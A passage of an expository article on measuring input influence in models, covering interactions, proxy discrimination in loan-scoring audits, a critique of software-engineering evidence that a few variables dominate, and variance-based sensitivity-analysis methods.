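# When a few inputs dominate a model: what that permits in explanations and fairness audits

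## What it means for a few inputs to decide a model's output

Input influence, or feature importance, is the degree to which a model's output depends on each of its inputs. Lenders, regulators and researchers measure it mainly to explain why a model produced a given output and to check whether the model disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or age. Both tasks get harder as the number of inputs grows. A model with only twenty yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, too many for a person to examine. Some researchers think examining them all is unnecessary, because a handful of inputs control the output in most systems. Tim Menzies, a software engineering researcher at North Carolina State University, calls these inputs "keys". A more neutral name is "decisive inputs", meaning the few that account for most of the variation in a model's output.

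### A loan score

A trained model is a function that takes a list of inputs and returns an output. Anyone who can run it can change an input and see whether the output changes, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Suppose a lender uses a model to score applicants from 0 to 100 and approves everyone who scores 60 or above. The inputs are income, existing debt, the purpose of the loan, its term, the applicant's postcode, and whether the applicant listed a telephone number. Suppose at first that only income and debt affect the score, that each is either high or low, and that all four combinations are equally common. Everyone starts at 55 points. A high income adds 15 points and a low income subtracts 15. Low debt adds 10 and high debt subtracts 10. The possible scores are 80, 60, 50 and 30.

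The main effect of an input is the part of the output that depends on that input alone, averaged over all the others. Applicants with high incomes average 70 points, compared with 55 for all applicants, so the main effect of a high income is +15. In this simple model, the main effects add up to the whole score. Often they do not, and the remainder, which depends on two or more inputs jointly, is called interaction. If the lender penalized high debt only when income was low, debt and income would interact.

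Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give the standard formal version. When the inputs are independent of each other, a model F splits into

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

where f₀ is the average output, each fᵢ is a main effect, each fᵢⱼ is an interaction between two inputs, and later terms involve three inputs or more. To find any term, average the model over every input outside that term, then subtract all the lower-order terms. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that any square-integrable function (in practice, any model with finite variance) has a decomposition of this kind. What varies from model to model is how much of the output sits in the later terms.

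Measuring an input's influence means removing it from a function that expects a value for it. The usual solution is masking, which replaces the input with a neutral filler to see how the output changes. The filler for income might be one fixed figure, a figure drawn at random from all applicants, or a figure drawn from applicants who resemble this one in other respects. These choices can give different answers, so a list of "the top five inputs" depends partly on the method that produced it. Herbinger and colleagues trace most disagreement between explanation methods to the choice of filler and to how much of each interaction a method credits to the inputs involved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical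 rankings.

### An input that matters greatly and has no main effect

Now suppose the score depends only on the purpose and the term of the loan. The lender likes long loans for homes and short loans for cars, and dislikes the reverse. All four combinations are again equally common.

| | Car loan | Home loan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Long term | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

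The score is high when term and purpose match and low when they don't. Short and long loans both average 50, as do car and home loans, so both main effects are zero. Yet changing the term moves every applicant's score by 60 points. In the notation above, f₀ is 50 and the interaction is +30 for a match and −30 for a mismatch. A ranking by main effects would put term and purpose at the bottom, tied with inputs that the model ignores.

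Herbinger and colleagues use a toy model with the same property. It contains the term 3·X₁·X₂, where X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The separate effect of X₁ averages to zero over the whole population, but splitting the population by X₂ reveals an effect of 3·X₁ where X₂ is +1 and −3·X₁ where X₂ is −1.

The term's effects cancel exactly only when half the loans are for homes. If 70% were for homes, long loans would average 62 points and short ones 38, so the term would have a main effect even though the model hadn't changed. Main effects therefore depend on who applies as well as on the model. Exact cancellation is probably rare in real data, and partial cancellation is the more realistic concern. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that interactions drive much of the predictive power of machine-learning models.

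The same table can describe discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves only black men and white women, in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women. The example is artificial, but they found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that explanations can go wrong in the same way, since they may be equally good across races and across genders while misleading people who belong to both minority groups.

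### Protected attributes and proxies

Race and gender are protected attributes, characteristics for which the law restricts discrimination. In US lending, the main statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Lenders generally leave these attributes out of their models, but this does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs, called proxies, may carry the same information. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives the classic example of redlining, in which location stands in for ethnicity. The postcode in the loan score could be a proxy in the same way.

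Several inputs can together act as a proxy for a person's group, even when none of them looks suspicious by itself. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) describes a "triangulation effect", in which a flexible model combines ordinary inputs in ways that reveal that group.

### The inference from few inputs to a small audit

The argument for simple explanations and cheap audits runs as follows:

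1. A few inputs dominate the model's output.
2. So a short explanation in terms of those inputs is true to the model.
3. So an audit may look only at those inputs.

In *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")*, Menzies, Peng and Lustosa (2021) argue that when a few keys control a system, explaining and controlling it takes only a handful of "what-if" queries. They estimate that an audit might need to review as few as about ten features, but leave open whether all data sets have keys. Their estimate concerns accountability, where an outsider replays how a system came to its conclusions. For unfairness between social groups, they instead propose adjusting the learning process and scoring the results by each group's false-alarm rate. A discrimination audit that varies only the decisive inputs (a short-list audit) therefore goes further than they did, although it is a natural extension for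 anyone short of time. Menzies and Ganguly (2026), in *From Verification to Herding*, have since named the underlying claim about software "Sparsity of Influence".

Each step can fail separately. If many inputs each have a little influence, no small group dominates, and there is no short list to work from.

An explanation can list the few inputs that decide a model's output and still be wrong about how they combine. In the table of terms and purposes, two inputs account for the whole score, so the list of decisive inputs is short and correct. But an explanation that gave each input a separate weight would predict 50 for everybody and be 30 points out every time, because it would leave out the rule that connects the two inputs.

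The audit can fail even when the explanation is almost perfect. Suppose the score based on income and debt also deducts 6 points from applicants who list no telephone number. These applicants are 10% of the total and make up the whole of one protected group, which has the same incomes and debts as everyone else. Income and debt still account for 99% of the variance in scores. With the approval line at 60, however, the approval rate is 50% for applicants who list a number and 25% for those who do not, because the deduction lowers the score of someone with a high income and high debt from 60 to 54. An auditor who compared the two approval rates would see the gap, but one who varied only income and debt would not find its source.

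Hurlin and colleagues found a real case somewhat like this one in a data set of 1,000 German consumer loans. One of their models, a decision tree without gender among its inputs, failed a statistical test of whether women and men had the same chance of a "good risk" rating. Fixing any one of six inputs at a suitable value for every applicant could remove the detected gap. Five were ordinary credit variables clearly correlated with default, gender or both. The sixth, whether the applicant had a telephone, correlated only weakly with both. Fixing it raised the test's p-value from 0.02 to 0.52, while the AUC (a measure of how well a score ranks good risks above bad ones, with 1 as perfect) fell only from 0.8393 to 0.8325. The researchers picked this tree because it failed the test, and they fitted and tested it on the same loans, so the result shows that the pattern can occur but is little evidence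 of how often it does.

### Three questions about influence

The failed audit stems from an ambiguity in the word "influence", which can refer to what changes the output most on average, what decided a particular case, or what harms a given group. Analysts measure average (global) influence over a population of cases, and influence on a particular case (local) over altered versions of that case. Measuring harm to a group requires comparing populations.

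In the loan score with the telephone penalty, the answers differ. Income has the most influence on average, accounting for about 69% of the variance. One refused applicant has a high income, high debt, no telephone number and a score of 54. Pointing to income would not show this applicant how to reverse the refusal, since it is already high. Either listing a number or paying down debt would be enough. The gap between the groups comes entirely from the telephone input.

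*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) makes this separation explicit. Its procedure replaces an input's value with one drawn at random from the population and records the change in a chosen quantity, which can be the share of all people whose classification changes, one person's classification, or the difference between two groups' approval rates.

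Their work also exposes a difficulty with what-if questions about individuals. Imagine a classifier that approves only people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing age or income alone does nothing, but changing both would reverse the decision. Such cases were common in a classifier trained on US census data. More than half of the 19,537 people examined had no single input with any influence on their outcome, so they would have learned nothing from what-if queries that changed one input at a time.

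Local methods can also reflect a model's global behavior, depending on the values they use to replace inputs. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, typically draws its replacement values from the whole data set. *VARSHAP* (2025) explains that SHAP can therefore give very different attributions to two models that behave identically around the case in question. The choice of baseline can similarly distort comparisons between groups. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) works through an example in which a model weighs income identically for two groups, but the analyst measures each person against their own group's baseline. An income of 60 against a baseline of 50 gets a credit of 10, while an income of 62 against a baseline of 55 gets only 7, so the model appears to treat the groups differently because their baselines differ.

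The audit step assumes that the inputs with the most influence on average are also the ones that cause any harm to a group. The evidence on this is mixed. Datta and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict arrests, and its most influential input on average was a history of drug use. This input was correlated with race, yet using it narrowed the gap between racial groups, so an auditor would have been wrong to blame it for the gap. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes earlier work by Babaei and colleagues on US mortgages, in which race seemed to have little influence across the full sample but a great deal among applications for large loans.

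Atif and Giudici's own analysis of 446,902 New York mortgage applications suggests the opposite. In all four models they tried, removing the purpose of the loan changed their measure of racial disparity far more than removing any other input. It also greatly reduced accuracy, so the same input mattered most for both. Whether removing it made the models fairer is less clear than they suggest. Their fairness score improved, but their simulations show that this score can move in the wrong direction when one group makes up 90% of the sample, as it did here. The test statistic that corrects for group size got worse in all four models. A lender who examined only the most predictive input would have found the one that most affected the disparity, but would still have needed to compare groups to learn that a significant disparity remained without it.

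## What the evidence from software shows about decisive variables

The claim that a few inputs control most systems comes from software engineering, as does most of the evidence its proponents offer. In one example from a 2021 paper by Menzies and colleagues, an analyst wants to choose a light, economical car with good acceleration from a set of 398. A short algorithm called KEYS0 picks two dissimilar cars and groups the others by which of the two they resemble. It then looks for a range of values that is common in the better group and rare in the other, discards every car outside that range, and repeats. After evaluating only four cars, it had reduced the choice to two conditions, four cylinders or fewer and one particular place of origin. Menzies and colleagues also describe a tool for planning software projects whose users had to answer at most six questions, although the data had 128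 features.

Menzies has suggested that this happens because programmers repeat familiar patterns and mostly change the code they already understand, so activity concentrates in a small part of any system. In *Model Review*, Menzies (2023) concluded that researchers should spend less effort on building models and more on making them easy to review, because very simple models had performed so well over two decades.

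Menzies and Ganguly have since made the broadest case for "Sparsity of Influence". They cite studies of industrial code in which 20% of the files contained 80% of the defects, and experiments in which most faults deliberately inserted into a program never affected its output. They also cite logic problems with thousands of variables that become easy once a solver has set about a dozen of them, and 63 software tasks for which their search program, EZR, found near-best settings from only 32 samples. In its strongest form, their claim is that fewer than ten variables usually govern what a program does, so anyone who finds them can steer the program without understanding the rest.

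The defect figures concern where programmers make mistakes, which reveals little about which inputs decide an output. The other arguments need a closer look.

### Counting states instead of inputs

The 2021 estimate that an audit might need to review only about ten features rests on a short calculation. A state is one combination of values for all of a system's variables. Menzies and colleagues reason that if a system commonly reaches only v states, about log₂ v yes-or-no features are enough to control it. They cite a medical monitoring system in which 49 states covered 91% of the probability, and infer that it has about six decisive inputs. The same calculation gives about ten for a system with a thousand common states.

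A system with 49 states may need far more than six inputs to tell them apart, even though six binary digits can give each state a different label (2⁶ is 64). The digits in a label need not correspond to any of the system's inputs. Suppose a system has 49 on-off inputs and 49 states, with exactly one input on in each state. An auditor needs 48 of the inputs to tell the states apart, because ignoring any two would make the two states in which those inputs are on look identical. Someone could construct six new features that distinguish all the states, the first of which might mean "one of inputs 1 to 24 is on". But nobody could use such a feature to explain a decision in terms of a single input, or to test a single input.

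The logarithm therefore gives the smallest number of binary inputs that could distinguish the states, and the real number may be several times larger. The logarithm also doesn't determine how many inputs affect the output, since a model that gives the same score in all 49 states depends on none of them.

In *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, which dates from 1994, Druzdzel (2013) calculated the 49 states in the medical example from a probabilistic model of anesthesia patients, using 13 of its 38 variables. Menzies and colleagues, however, describe the states as logged observations. (Druzdzel's breakdown of the states adds up to 59, not 49, though this hardly affects the logarithm.) He explains the concentration without appealing to influence. The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its separate values, so when most variables have one very common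 value, a few combinations take up most of the total.

One of Druzdzel's simulations used ten binary variables, each with one value that occurs 90% of the time and another that occurs 10% of the time. If the variables are independent, 56 of the 1,024 possible states cover 93% of cases, and taking the logarithm again gives an estimate of six decisive inputs. But a score that counted the rare values would depend equally on all ten variables, so a few states can cover most cases even when no small group of inputs dominates the result.

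Menzies and colleagues apply the same logarithm to support vector machines, which classify cases by drawing a boundary between two groups. The support vectors are the training examples that determine the boundary's position. One model used 271 of them to identify security flaws among 28,750 functions in Mozilla's code, and another used 300 to label 6,000 code changes on GitHub. From these counts they infer that each model has about nine decisive inputs. But a support vector is an example with a value for every input, so the number of support vectors does not limit the number of inputs that matter. A model trained on two cases, one with 100 inputs all on and the other with all of them off, would have two support vectors. That would imply a single decisive input, but the boundary gives all 100 inputs equal weight.

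### Logic problems with small backdoors

The evidence from logic concerns satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a formula true. Engineers can express many planning and circuit-checking tasks in this form. Williams, Gomes and Selman, in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003), found that a solver could often finish such a problem quickly once it had correctly set a small group of variables, which they called a backdoor. In one logistics problem with 6,783 variables (Menzies and Ganguly give 6,750), the backdoor contained 12. In their other four examples, it contained between 14 and 53, never much more than 1% of the total.

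These figures depend on the solver setting the 12 variables to the right values. Under the current definitions, given in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026), a set of variables is a weak backdoor if at least one assignment to them leaves an easy formula that has a solution. It is a strong backdoor if every assignment leaves an easy formula, whether or not that formula has a solution. Williams and colleagues defined both kinds but measured only the weak kind, by recording how few variables their solver had to set before its shortcuts produced a solution.

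So the 12 variables are enough to find one solution with that solver. The other 6,771 may still matter a great deal, since changing any one of them could make the formula false. Even a strong backdoor would only replace one hard problem with many easy ones. Covering every assignment would require solving 2ᵏ formulas for a backdoor of k variables, or 4,096 for 12 variables and about nine quadrillion for 53.

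Tiny backdoors are also unlikely to be typical. In *The Backdoor Key*, Ruan, Kautz and Horvitz (2004) judged that methods that exploit backdoors were practical for those of up to about 20 variables, and that the vast majority of interesting problems had larger ones. Menzies and Ganguly's own table includes backdoors of 167 and 290 variables.

Ruan and colleagues also found that the size of a backdoor poorly predicted how long a problem took to solve. In their graph-coloring experiments, the problems with the largest backdoors were the easiest. The share of backdoor variables whose correct values depended on the others was a better predictor, because a solver that sets one of these wrongly can make the rest of the problem unsolvable. A short list of variables can still be hard to work with if they constrain one another.

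### What a fast search reveals

EZR offers more direct evidence, because it works on measured results from software. Its task is to find a good setting, such as a choice of database options that gives high speed and low memory use, when each measurement is expensive. Menzies and Ganguly describe the procedure as follows:

1. Draw four settings at random and measure the results.
2. Score each setting by its distance from an ideal point at which every goal is fully met.
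3. Sort the N settings measured so far. Call the top √N "best" and the others "rest".
4. Divide each input into ranges and score each range by P(range | best)² / P(range | rest), with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Values that are common among the best settings and rare among the rest score highly.
5. Draw new settings that fall within the top-scoring ranges and are otherwise random, then return to step 2.

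Menzies and Ganguly measured success on a scale where 0% is the average setting and 100% is the best one known. Across the 63 tasks, the program EZR reached 62% with 8 samples, 80% with 16, 90% with 32, 91% with 64 and 92% with 128. They take the sharp flattening after 32 samples as proof of sparsity, arguing that if hundreds of variables mattered, EZR would have needed hundreds of samples to learn about them.

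But a search can succeed quickly without identifying which variables matter. Suppose that 5% of all settings are good enough. The chance that 32 random draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. This chance does not depend on the number of inputs, so random draws would find the best 5% just as fast if the score depended equally on a thousand inputs. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) use the same formula to explain why about 60 samples should be enough for this kind of task, and their derivation does not assume that few inputs matter.

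Defenders of the sparsity claim can reply that EZR should do better than random search if it has found the controlling inputs. Ganguly and Menzies compared the two on a larger collection of 127 tasks, with 20 runs of each method. The table gives the average result on the same kind of scale.

| Settings measured | 6 | 12 | 24 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZR | 51% | 65% | 74% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
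| Random search | 54% | 64% | 73% | 78% | 83% | 87% |

EZR scored one point higher than random search with 24 settings, four points higher with 50 and five with 100. This advantage matters when measurements are hard to obtain, but random search achieved most of the same improvement. EZR's scores were also lower than in the 63-task study, where it reached 90% with 32 samples.

Even the small advantage is weak evidence about individual inputs. The version of EZR in this comparison skips the scoring of ranges in step 4. It favors untested settings that are closer overall to a typical member of the "best" group than to a typical member of the "rest". Such a method can beat random search because similar settings give similar results, however many inputs affect those results.

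If each score were the sum of many small, independent effects, the scores would follow a bell curve, and the best of 24 random draws from a table of 10,000 settings would get only about halfway from the average score to the best. Random search got 73% of the way, so good settings are evidently more common in these tasks than they would be under a bell curve. A few dominant inputs could produce this pattern, but so could many inputs if numerous combinations of them perform almost equally well.

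In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) offer probably the best evidence that a few inputs can dominate a model. They grew small decision trees from the settings that EZR had measured on more than 120 tasks. Every tree used fewer than ten inputs, even when more than a thousand were available, and the recommendations were no worse on the tasks where the trees ignored the most inputs. So a handful of inputs is often enough to find a good setting in this kind of data.

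These results do not show that the other inputs have little effect. The trees are small partly because each is built from only a few dozen measured cases, too few to support many splits. The scoring is also generous. Each tree recommends five settings from data it has not seen, and only the best of the five counts. Any setting close enough to the best known receives full marks. A tree could therefore score very well while predicting most of the other settings poorly.

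### Finding one good setting and vouching for every case

Menzies and Ganguly themselves distinguish between two aims. Verification means showing that the system S behaves validly for every input x. Their alternative, which they call herding, means finding a single input x′ whose result is better than some threshold τ:

- Verification: for all x, S(x) is valid.
- Herding: find an x′ such that Utility(S(x′)) > τ.

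All the EZR results concern herding, whereas a discrimination audit is closer to verification. An audit often compares rates between groups, so it does not usually have to prove that every decision is valid, but it does have to account for the people who actually apply. A lender cannot answer a complaint about its treatment of one group by pointing to an applicant whom the model treated well.

Such tasks require very different amounts of evidence. By Ganguly and Menzies's formulas, about 60 samples are enough to find a near-best setting, but picking the single best of many options takes thousands. Certifying a system against requirements that nobody has written yet, such as future laws on driverless cars, takes more than 10¹⁵ samples. Ganguly and Menzies advise against using their simple methods for safety-critical work, or wherever 90–95% of the best result is not good enough.

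An audit also has to deal with rare cases, which a search for good settings can ignore. In Druzdzel's example, the most common states had 91% of the probability, and more than 500,000 others shared the remaining 9%. Among 100,000 loan applicants, 9% would be 9,000 people, and a model could discriminate against a small group whose members were all among those 9,000.

Ganguly and Menzies propose a test for whether a data set suits simple methods, but it can also miss small groups of cases. The analyst divides the data into buckets along a few dimensions, then divides the number of occupied buckets by the number of rows. A ratio below 0.05 suggests that 50 samples should be enough, while a ratio of 0.2 or more suggests that a more sophisticated method is needed. In one data set, 10,000 rows filled only about 100 of 4,096 possible buckets. To remove noise, the test counts a bucket as occupied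 only if it contains at least twice as many rows as there are dimensions. With four dimensions, the minimum is eight rows, so a cluster of seven unusual applicants would not count. Like the count of 49 states, the ratio measures how the cases cluster, not how many inputs affect the output.

### Open doubts and missing replications

The later work does not settle whether all data sets have decisive inputs, a question raised in the 2021 paper. Menzies and Ganguly suspect that software is sparse because human programmers can keep only a few things in mind at once. Large language models do not share that limit, so the code they write might have dense dependencies among far more than ten variables. Menzies and Ganguly call this possibility "Alien Code" and leave it to future research. A similar doubt applies to a credit model whose rules come from a learning algorithm, because nobody had to keep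 those rules in mind to write them.

Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly limit their claims to optimization tasks on tabular data in software engineering, and do not expect them to carry over to vision, speech, text generation or safety-critical certification. Their collection includes a few data sets on bank customers, loans and employees, but they use these to test whether a program can find a good row, not whether a model treats groups alike.

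According to the main paper, independent replication "remains open". Two companion studies agree with its results, but both share authors with it, as does the collection of tasks. One is the comparison of EZR with other optimizers. The other, *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025), reportedly found that EZR's trees ranked features about as well as SHAP while using far fewer labeled cases.

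*Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about naming the decisive variables. It used 23 software data sets to test four programs that infer cause and effect. Switching programs, taking a different 90% sample or moving to another version of the same software often changed more than half of the causal links. In one project, longer code appeared to cause bugs in one release, but the direction was reversed in another. These programs had only past records to work from, whereas an auditor who can run the deployed model can test an input's influence directly by changing it and recording the new output.

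## Measuring how much of the output a few inputs account for

An auditor who can run a model on any inputs can measure how much of its output each input accounts for. The usual tools come from global sensitivity analysis, which studies how variation in a model's inputs produces variation in its output across a population of cases. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes Ilya Sobol's variance-based approach as widely used. It splits the model into an average, main effects and interactions, then assigns each effect and interaction a share of the output's variance. The basic method requires independent inputs, because the contributions of correlated inputs can't be cleanly separated.

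### Splitting a function and its variance

Consider a model with four independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability:

f = x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + x₃·x₄

The average output over all 16 combinations is 0, so the constant term is 0. Averaging over the other inputs and subtracting the simpler pieces, as in the loan examples, gives the main effects x₁ and 0.5·x₂. The last term, x₃·x₄, is purely an interaction, like the match between loan term and purpose, so neither x₃ nor x₄ has a main effect.

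Each piece produced by this procedure averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. As a result, no two pieces are correlated. For example, x₃ and x₃·x₄ share an input, and their covariance is the average of their product. Averaging over x₄ first, with x₃ fixed, gives zero, because x₄ appears only in the second piece, which averages to zero over it. The same argument works for any pair, since two different pieces must differ in at least one input. It relies on the inputs being independent, so that averaging over x₄ doesn't change the distribution of x₃.

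Since the pieces are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output:

Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + …

Here Vᵢ is the variance of a main effect, Vᵢⱼ is the variance of an interaction between two inputs, and later terms involve three or more inputs. In the example, the variances are 1 for x₁, 0.25 for x₂ and 1 for the interaction, which add up to 2.25.

### First-order and total indices

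The first-order index of an input is the share of the output variance due to its main effect:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f) = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The expression E[f | xᵢ] means the average output among cases with a given value of xᵢ. The total index Tᵢ adds the variance of every interaction that includes the input. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use a formula for it that avoids working out any of the pieces:

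Tᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2·Var(f))

Here x is a random case, and x′ is the same case with a new random value for input i. For example, drawing a new value for x₃ leaves it unchanged half the time and flips it the other half. A flip changes f by 2, so the squared difference is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2. Half of that is 1, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.44.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
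|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x₂ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.44 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.44 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 1.44 |

An analyst who ranked the inputs by main effects would keep x₁ and x₂ and discard x₃ and x₄, which together account for 44% of the variance.

The table also contains two signs that would have warned the analyst. First, the first-order indices sum to only 0.56, and the missing 0.44 is the share due to interactions. Second, the total indices of x₃ and x₄ are far above their first-order indices, so both inputs act through interactions. In the earlier table of loan terms and purposes, these signs would be as strong as possible, with first-order indices of 0 and total indices of 1. But total indices do not identify which inputs interact with each other. If twenty inputs had high total indices and no main effects, an analyst would need a separate search to find that out.

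The total indices add up to more than 1 because they count the interaction twice, once for x₃ and once for x₄. Hoyt and Owen use this sum as a measure of complexity called the mean dimension. It is the average order of the pieces, weighted by their variances, where a main effect has order 1. An additive model has a mean dimension of 1, and a model that consists of a single interaction among all d inputs has a mean dimension of d.

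### Choosing the output and the population

The auditor must decide which output to study before measuring anything. A lender's model produces a score, but applicants receive a decision, and the two can depend mainly on different inputs. The loan score in the earlier example depends on income and debt and deducts 6 points from the 10% of applicants who list no telephone. With an approval threshold of 60, the total indices are as follows.

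| Input | Total index for the score | Total index for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Telephone | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Debt moves every applicant's score by 20 points, but it changes the decision only for people with a high income and no telephone, who are 5% of applicants. Having a telephone changes the decision for everyone with a high income and high debt, who are 25% of applicants. An analyst would rank the telephone last, far behind the other inputs, by its effect on the score, but above debt by its effect on decisions.

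Hoyt and Owen found a similar contrast in a small neural network that recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. The network computes a raw score for each of the ten digits, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The mean dimension of the raw scores was between 1.35 and 1.92 under all 13 ways of sampling the pixels. For the probabilities, it ranged from 2.8 to 36 when the pixel values came from real images of a single digit. Exponentiating turns sums into products, which contain high-order interactions, so the same network can look simple when an analyst examines its raw scores and complicated when they examine its probabilities.

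A third option is to study which inputs are associated with the model's errors. This is harder because the analysis has to use past cases. An auditor can invent an applicant and obtain a score, but cannot observe whether that applicant would have repaid. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) proposes a method for when only a fixed sample is available. The method fits a second model to the sample and uses it to estimate first-order indices. A companion index measures how much worse predictions become when an input is unavailable, across different combinations of the other inputs.

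Total indices, like main effects, depend on who applies, so the choice of population matters as much as the choice of output. If x₄ in the four-input model equaled +1 in 90% of cases instead of half, its total index would drop from 0.44 to 0.16. An audit would naturally draw each input's values from the records of actual applicants. Using a range chosen for convenience, such as every income from zero to a million, would measure the model's behavior on values that few applicants have.

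Drawing inputs independently can produce unrealistic combinations, even when each value is realistic on its own. When Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel separately from pictures of the digit 7, the results did not resemble real images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They still thought this was the most relevant of their sampling methods, but that a way to avoid the independence assumption would be valuable.

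### Screening out inert inputs

Estimating indices for hundreds of inputs takes many runs of the model, so analysts often begin with a cheaper method that looks for inputs with no noticeable effect. The most common one comes from Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It works like this:

1. Choose a random starting case and run the model.
2. Change one input by a fixed step, run the model again, and record the change in output divided by the size of the step. This is the input's elementary effect.
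3. Leave that input at its new value and change another one, continuing until every input has changed once.
4. Repeat from several new starting cases, usually between four and ten.
5. For each input, calculate the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects.

With ten starting cases, a model with 500 inputs requires 10 × 501 = 5,010 runs. If the standard deviation of an input's effect is well above zero, the effect varies from case to case, either because it is nonlinear or because the input interacts with other inputs.

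The mean of the elementary effects can mislead for the same reason a main effect can. In the four-input model, raising x₃ from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the output when x₄ is +1 and subtracts 2 when x₄ is −1, so the elementary effects cancel. Later versions of the method therefore average the absolute values, which gives x₃ and x₄ the same importance as x₁.

Morris emphasized that the method has the advantage of not assuming that only a few inputs matter, so it suits an audit meant to test that assumption. But ten starting cases are too few to detect rare effects reliably. An input that changes the output in only 5% of cases has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of showing no effect in any of the ten. Debt is such an input if the output is the lender's decision, so a quick screening could easily discard it.

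### Estimating the indices

The standard way to estimate the indices of the remaining inputs uses pairs of random cases:

1. Draw two independent samples, A and B, of N cases each.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A in which the values of that input come from B. Call the copy Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on A, B and all d copies, for a total of N(d+2) runs.
4. Estimate the first-order variance Vᵢ as the average of f(B)·(f(Aᵢ) − f(A)).
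5. Estimate the numerator of the total index as half the average of (f(A) − f(Aᵢ))².
6. Divide both by the variance of the output.

Step 4 works because a case in B and its counterpart in Aᵢ share only the value of input i. If their outputs tend to be high or low together, only input i can be the cause. In step 5, each pair of cases differs only in input i, so any difference in output must involve that input.

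With N = 1,000 and d = 500, the procedure takes 502,000 runs. A credit model that scores thousands of applicants a second can finish these in minutes, but a model that takes one second per run would need almost six days. If screening has reduced the list to 40 inputs, the auditor can treat the other 460 as a single input by drawing new values for all of them together. The estimate then takes 43,000 runs, and the group's total index shows whether the screening missed anything important.

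An auditor who needs only the total indices can reduce the number of runs a little further. Hoyt and Owen compared several ways of arranging the runs. One, called winding stairs, changes the inputs one after another in a cycle and compares each output with the one before. It needs as few as Nd + 1 runs, and a variant with slightly more runs gave the most precise estimates of the digit network's mean dimension. Measuring every interaction separately is feasible only for small models. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the usual number of runs as 2ᵈ·N, which for 20 inputs and N = 1,000 is about a billion.

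When each run is slow or expensive, analysts can fit a fast stand-in, or surrogate, to a modest number of runs and calculate the indices from that. For some types of surrogate, the indices follow directly from the fitted coefficients, without further sampling. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* explains how Bayesian surrogates also provide a range of plausible values for each index. This range reflects uncertainty about the surrogate's fit, but it can be too narrow if the surrogate has the wrong form. If the surrogate has no interaction terms, the calculated interaction indices will be zero even when the real model has many interactions.

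Estimates from the model itself need confidence intervals too. In the four-input example, with 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error for x₃ is about 0.03 for the total index and about 0.06 for the first-order index. An input with no main effect could therefore easily appear to account for 5% of the variance, or an impossible −5%. The first-order margin is much wider if the average output is far from zero, as with a loan score of 55, so the analyst should subtract the average before applying step 4. Errors can also accumulate across hundreds of inputs, so a low sum of first-order indices is a reliable warning only if the sum has its own confidence interval.

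A simple way to obtain intervals is to repeat the whole procedure several times with fresh random draws and apply Student's t formula to the results. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports a comparison by L'Ecuyer and colleagues, which used samples that cover the input space more evenly than ordinary random draws. Student's t intervals fell short of their nominal 95% coverage in only 3 of 2,400 test cases, all with just five repetitions. The percentile bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the results, fell short in 1,689 cases. The tests covered averages rather than sensitivity indices, but the numerators in steps 4 and 5 are also averages.

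Dividing by a very small variance can also produce impossible estimates. Two of Hoyt and Owen's estimates of mean dimension were 936 and 4,109, although the true value cannot exceed 784, the number of pixels. Both were for an output that barely varied under their artificial pixel values. An auditor who tests a model on a population where it approves nearly everybody could run into the same problem.

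### How many inputs, and how many at a time

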